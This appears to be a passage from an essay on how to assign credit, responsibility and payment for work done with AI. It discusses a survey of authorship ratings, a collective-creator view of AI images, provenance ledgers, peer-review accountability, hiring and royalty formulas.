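Most people don't apply any of these rules when they decide how much credit someone deserves. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner, then rate how much authorship credit the partner should get for various contributions. The partner was an AI system for about half of the employees, chosen at random, and a human colleague for the rest.

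The scale runs from −3 (the participant is the only author) to 3 (the partner is the only author), with 0 meaning equal authorship. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrected spelling and grammar** | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| **Elaborated on ideas** | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| **Wrote about half of the text** | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| **Wrote most of the text** | 0.59 | 1.19 |
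| **Wrote all of the text when asked** | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The AI got less credit than a human colleague for nearly every contribution. When the partner wrote all of the text, the average rating gave a human colleague sole authorship, but with an AI partner it left the participant with an acknowledgement. The gap was not significant for some contributions, such as adding new ideas. The AI got slightly more credit than the human in two cases where the partner acted without being asked, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

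If people based credit only on what a partner contributed, the two columns should be the same. One explanation for the difference is prejudice against AI. Another is that people also reward effort and skill, or want to encourage a colleague to help again, and think these reasons don't apply to software. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and neither can any measurement of the text, since the text is the same in both cases.

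The ratings aren't shares either, because they are averages over ordered categories such as "acknowledged" and "secondary author", and the steps between them may not be equal. Participants also tended to favour themselves. He and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the questions described the work as "yours".

### Creation by a collective

On the philosophical side, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that asking for *the* creator of an AI-generated picture is usually a mistake. A collective creates it, and its members can include the user, the AI system and the artists whose work was in the training data. Each has a stronger or weaker claim to be a creator, depending on several features of the contribution:

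- *relevance*, or how different the picture would have been without it
- *control* over how the picture turned out
- *originality*
- *time and effort*
- *leadership and independence*, meaning the pursuit of a particular goal and the ability to work without detailed guidance
- *directness*, or how closely the contribution shaped this particular picture

None of these features is always necessary or sufficient. Suppose Jake types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and is happy with whatever comes out. The generator has a stronger claim to authorship than Jake. Jill, an experienced artist, starts with her own sketch of a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand and adjusts the pose and composition until the picture matches what she had in mind. Her claim is much stronger than Jake's, and the same generator is closer to being a tool.

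Directness helps separate contributions that shape a result from those that only make it possible, which simple counterfactuals can't do. A friend who lends a painter a free studio may be indispensable but doesn't affect what any particular painting looks like. For the same reason, the company that built an image generator usually has a weak claim to a specific picture. The electricity supplier has almost none, although the picture wouldn't exist without electricity.

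This account would probably treat Allen more generously than the Copyright Office does. His hundreds of attempts would count as effort, and his pursuit of a particular kind of picture would count as leadership. Both views could be right, because Allen could have a partial claim to credit that is too weak to justify a legal right to stop others from copying the picture.

A claim to credit can be stronger or weaker without being a percentage share. Khosrowi and colleagues rate each feature only as high or low, and they offer no method for dividing credit. To get a percentage, somebody would have to decide how much originality counts as much as an hour of effort, and compare Jill's hours with the generator's effort, which Khosrowi and colleagues suggest measuring by the amount of computation. Their account is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people arguing about Allen's picture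 may find that they agree about his effort and disagree only about how much effort should matter.

### Provenance ledgers

All of these approaches need evidence of who did what. In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani added nine AI-specific roles to those in CRediT and built a *provenance ledger*, a log that automatically records each exchange between a researcher and a language model. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who changes an old entry without recalculating all the later codes leaves a detectable mismatch.

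They tested the ledger on 250 questions about how pieces of work had come about, for which the right answers were known.

| Available record | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| **Full ledger** | 94% |
| **Roles and timeline** | 72% |
| **Roles only** | 68% |
| **CRediT statement** | 18% |
| **Statement that AI was or was not used** | 0% |

Readers should be able to answer more questions from a detailed log than from a single yes or no, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. The more useful result is that the AI-specific roles alone raised the score from 18% to 68%. A journal could ask for these roles without collecting every prompt.

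Bansal and Gangwani also report that language models playing the part of reviewers rated the attribution of credit as much fairer when ledgers were used. This is weak evidence about what people would think.

A ledger records only what passes through it, so it can't show whether the researcher got an idea from another chatbot before typing it in. Amin and colleagues proved that chat transcripts have this limit. A ledger also doesn't weight the events it records. In the case study of scientific software, the supervision log contains three decisive interventions among many routine ones, but a person had to recognise them as decisive.

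### When nobody owns the judgement

Some people worry that if nobody can separate the contributions to a piece of work, nobody will be responsible for it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls the blending of contributions *contribution dissolution* and gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits a chatbot's objections to a paper without being able to explain or defend them. The reviewer is formally responsible for the review, but no person made the judgement in it.

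Finding out that the reviewer used AI doesn't settle the matter, because another reviewer might get the same objection from a chatbot, check it against the paper, agree with it and be able to defend it. Both reviewers' logs would show that the objection came from the chatbot. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML banned AI on one of its two reviewing tracks, used hidden prompts to catch people who broke the rule, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye objects that such detection shows little about which reviewers could have defended what they wrote.

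Ye instead proposes listing the judgements that a person must own, such as whether a paper is new and whether to accept it. For each one, somebody must understand the reasoning, endorse the conclusion and be prepared to correct it. This doesn't require anyone to trace where every idea came from.

The proposal works because responsibility doesn't have to add up to 1. Two authors can each be fully responsible for a proof, even if a model found it. Institutions can therefore assign responsibility before the work starts, without knowing how much each person or model will contribute. But the person who signs also needs the time, knowledge and authority to reject what the AI produced. If a hospital made one doctor sign off on 500 AI-written reports a day, that doctor would take the blame for mistakes that nobody could realistically have caught.

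### Careers

University hiring committees can use roles and signatures, even though these may seem too vague, because they only have to compare candidates. Descriptions of what each candidate did are often better for this than a number that combines everything.

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) suggest judging a theorem on its mathematical merits, regardless of how much AI helped. They used AI to prove five new results in Banach space theory, and they worry that if such results count for less, researchers could gain by hiding the AI's role, or could avoid using AI on their best ideas for fear of losing the credit.

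This is right about the theorem, whose value to mathematics doesn't depend on who found it. It is less convincing as a rule for hiring, because the committee wants to know what the candidate will be able to do next. A theorem that a widely available model proved from a one-line prompt is poor evidence of that. However, Acuaviva and Acuaviva also say that authors should understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it, and a committee can test that in an interview.

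### Agreed formulas for money

A fixed sum of money does have to be divided into parts that add up to the total. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that software could trace which earlier work a discovery used and automatically pay small royalties to everyone involved. Unlike the record of what used what, the size of each payment would not be a fact, because a record that one proof used another doesn't show how much of the money should go to the older one.

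A funder can still have good reasons for dividing a payment in a particular way. Suppose a foundation offers 9,000 dollars for each solved problem in Cainelli and colleagues' collection. It agrees with everyone involved to pay 3,000 to the people who chose the problem and ran the models, 2,000 to the company that trained them, and 4,000 to the people who turn the solution into a readable paper. The foundation might pay most for the writing because it has plenty of unreadable solutions and too few people willing to work through them. The company's share is an agreed payment, not a measurement showing that training the models contributed 22% of the solution. If readable papers appeared quickly and good new problems became scarce, the foundation could move money from writing to choosing problems.

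People can therefore judge the formula by whether those affected accept it and whether it encourages useful work, rather than by its accuracy. The Shapley Royalty Share could be such a formula for a few large copyright owners.

A good formula should rely on facts the parties can check. The foundation can find out who submitted a problem and who signed the paper, but not what a mathematician would have done without AI. The formula should also not reward anyone for splitting one contribution into several or adding useless material. Fixed amounts for each role help, since two people who write a paper together share the same 4,000 dollars. This works only if nobody can add new roles later.

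As with the royalty scheme, the parties should agree on the formula before they know who will gain from it, but agreement means little if one side has no real choice. The Leiden Declaration notes that mathematicians often have a weaker bargaining position than the companies they work with. Some of the people affected won't take part in the negotiation, such as those whose papers were used to train the model. The foundation could set aside part of the money for them, or for a public good such as free access to journals, without claiming to know each person's share.

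Finally, the formula shouldn't reward people for hiding their use of AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that nobody can enforce a rule that requires proof of human contribution, and that penalising disclosure only leads to concealment. Suppose a prize pays 1,000 dollars for a proof found without AI and 600 for one found with it. If the organisers catch one in ten people who hide their use of AI, and pay them nothing, hiding it still earns 900 dollars on average. To bring that down to 600, the organisers would also have to fine everyone they catch 3,000 dollars, and they would sometimes fine innocent people.

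Paying the same amount in both cases would remove the incentive to lie. If the organisers want to reward unaided work, they can hold the competition in a room without computers.
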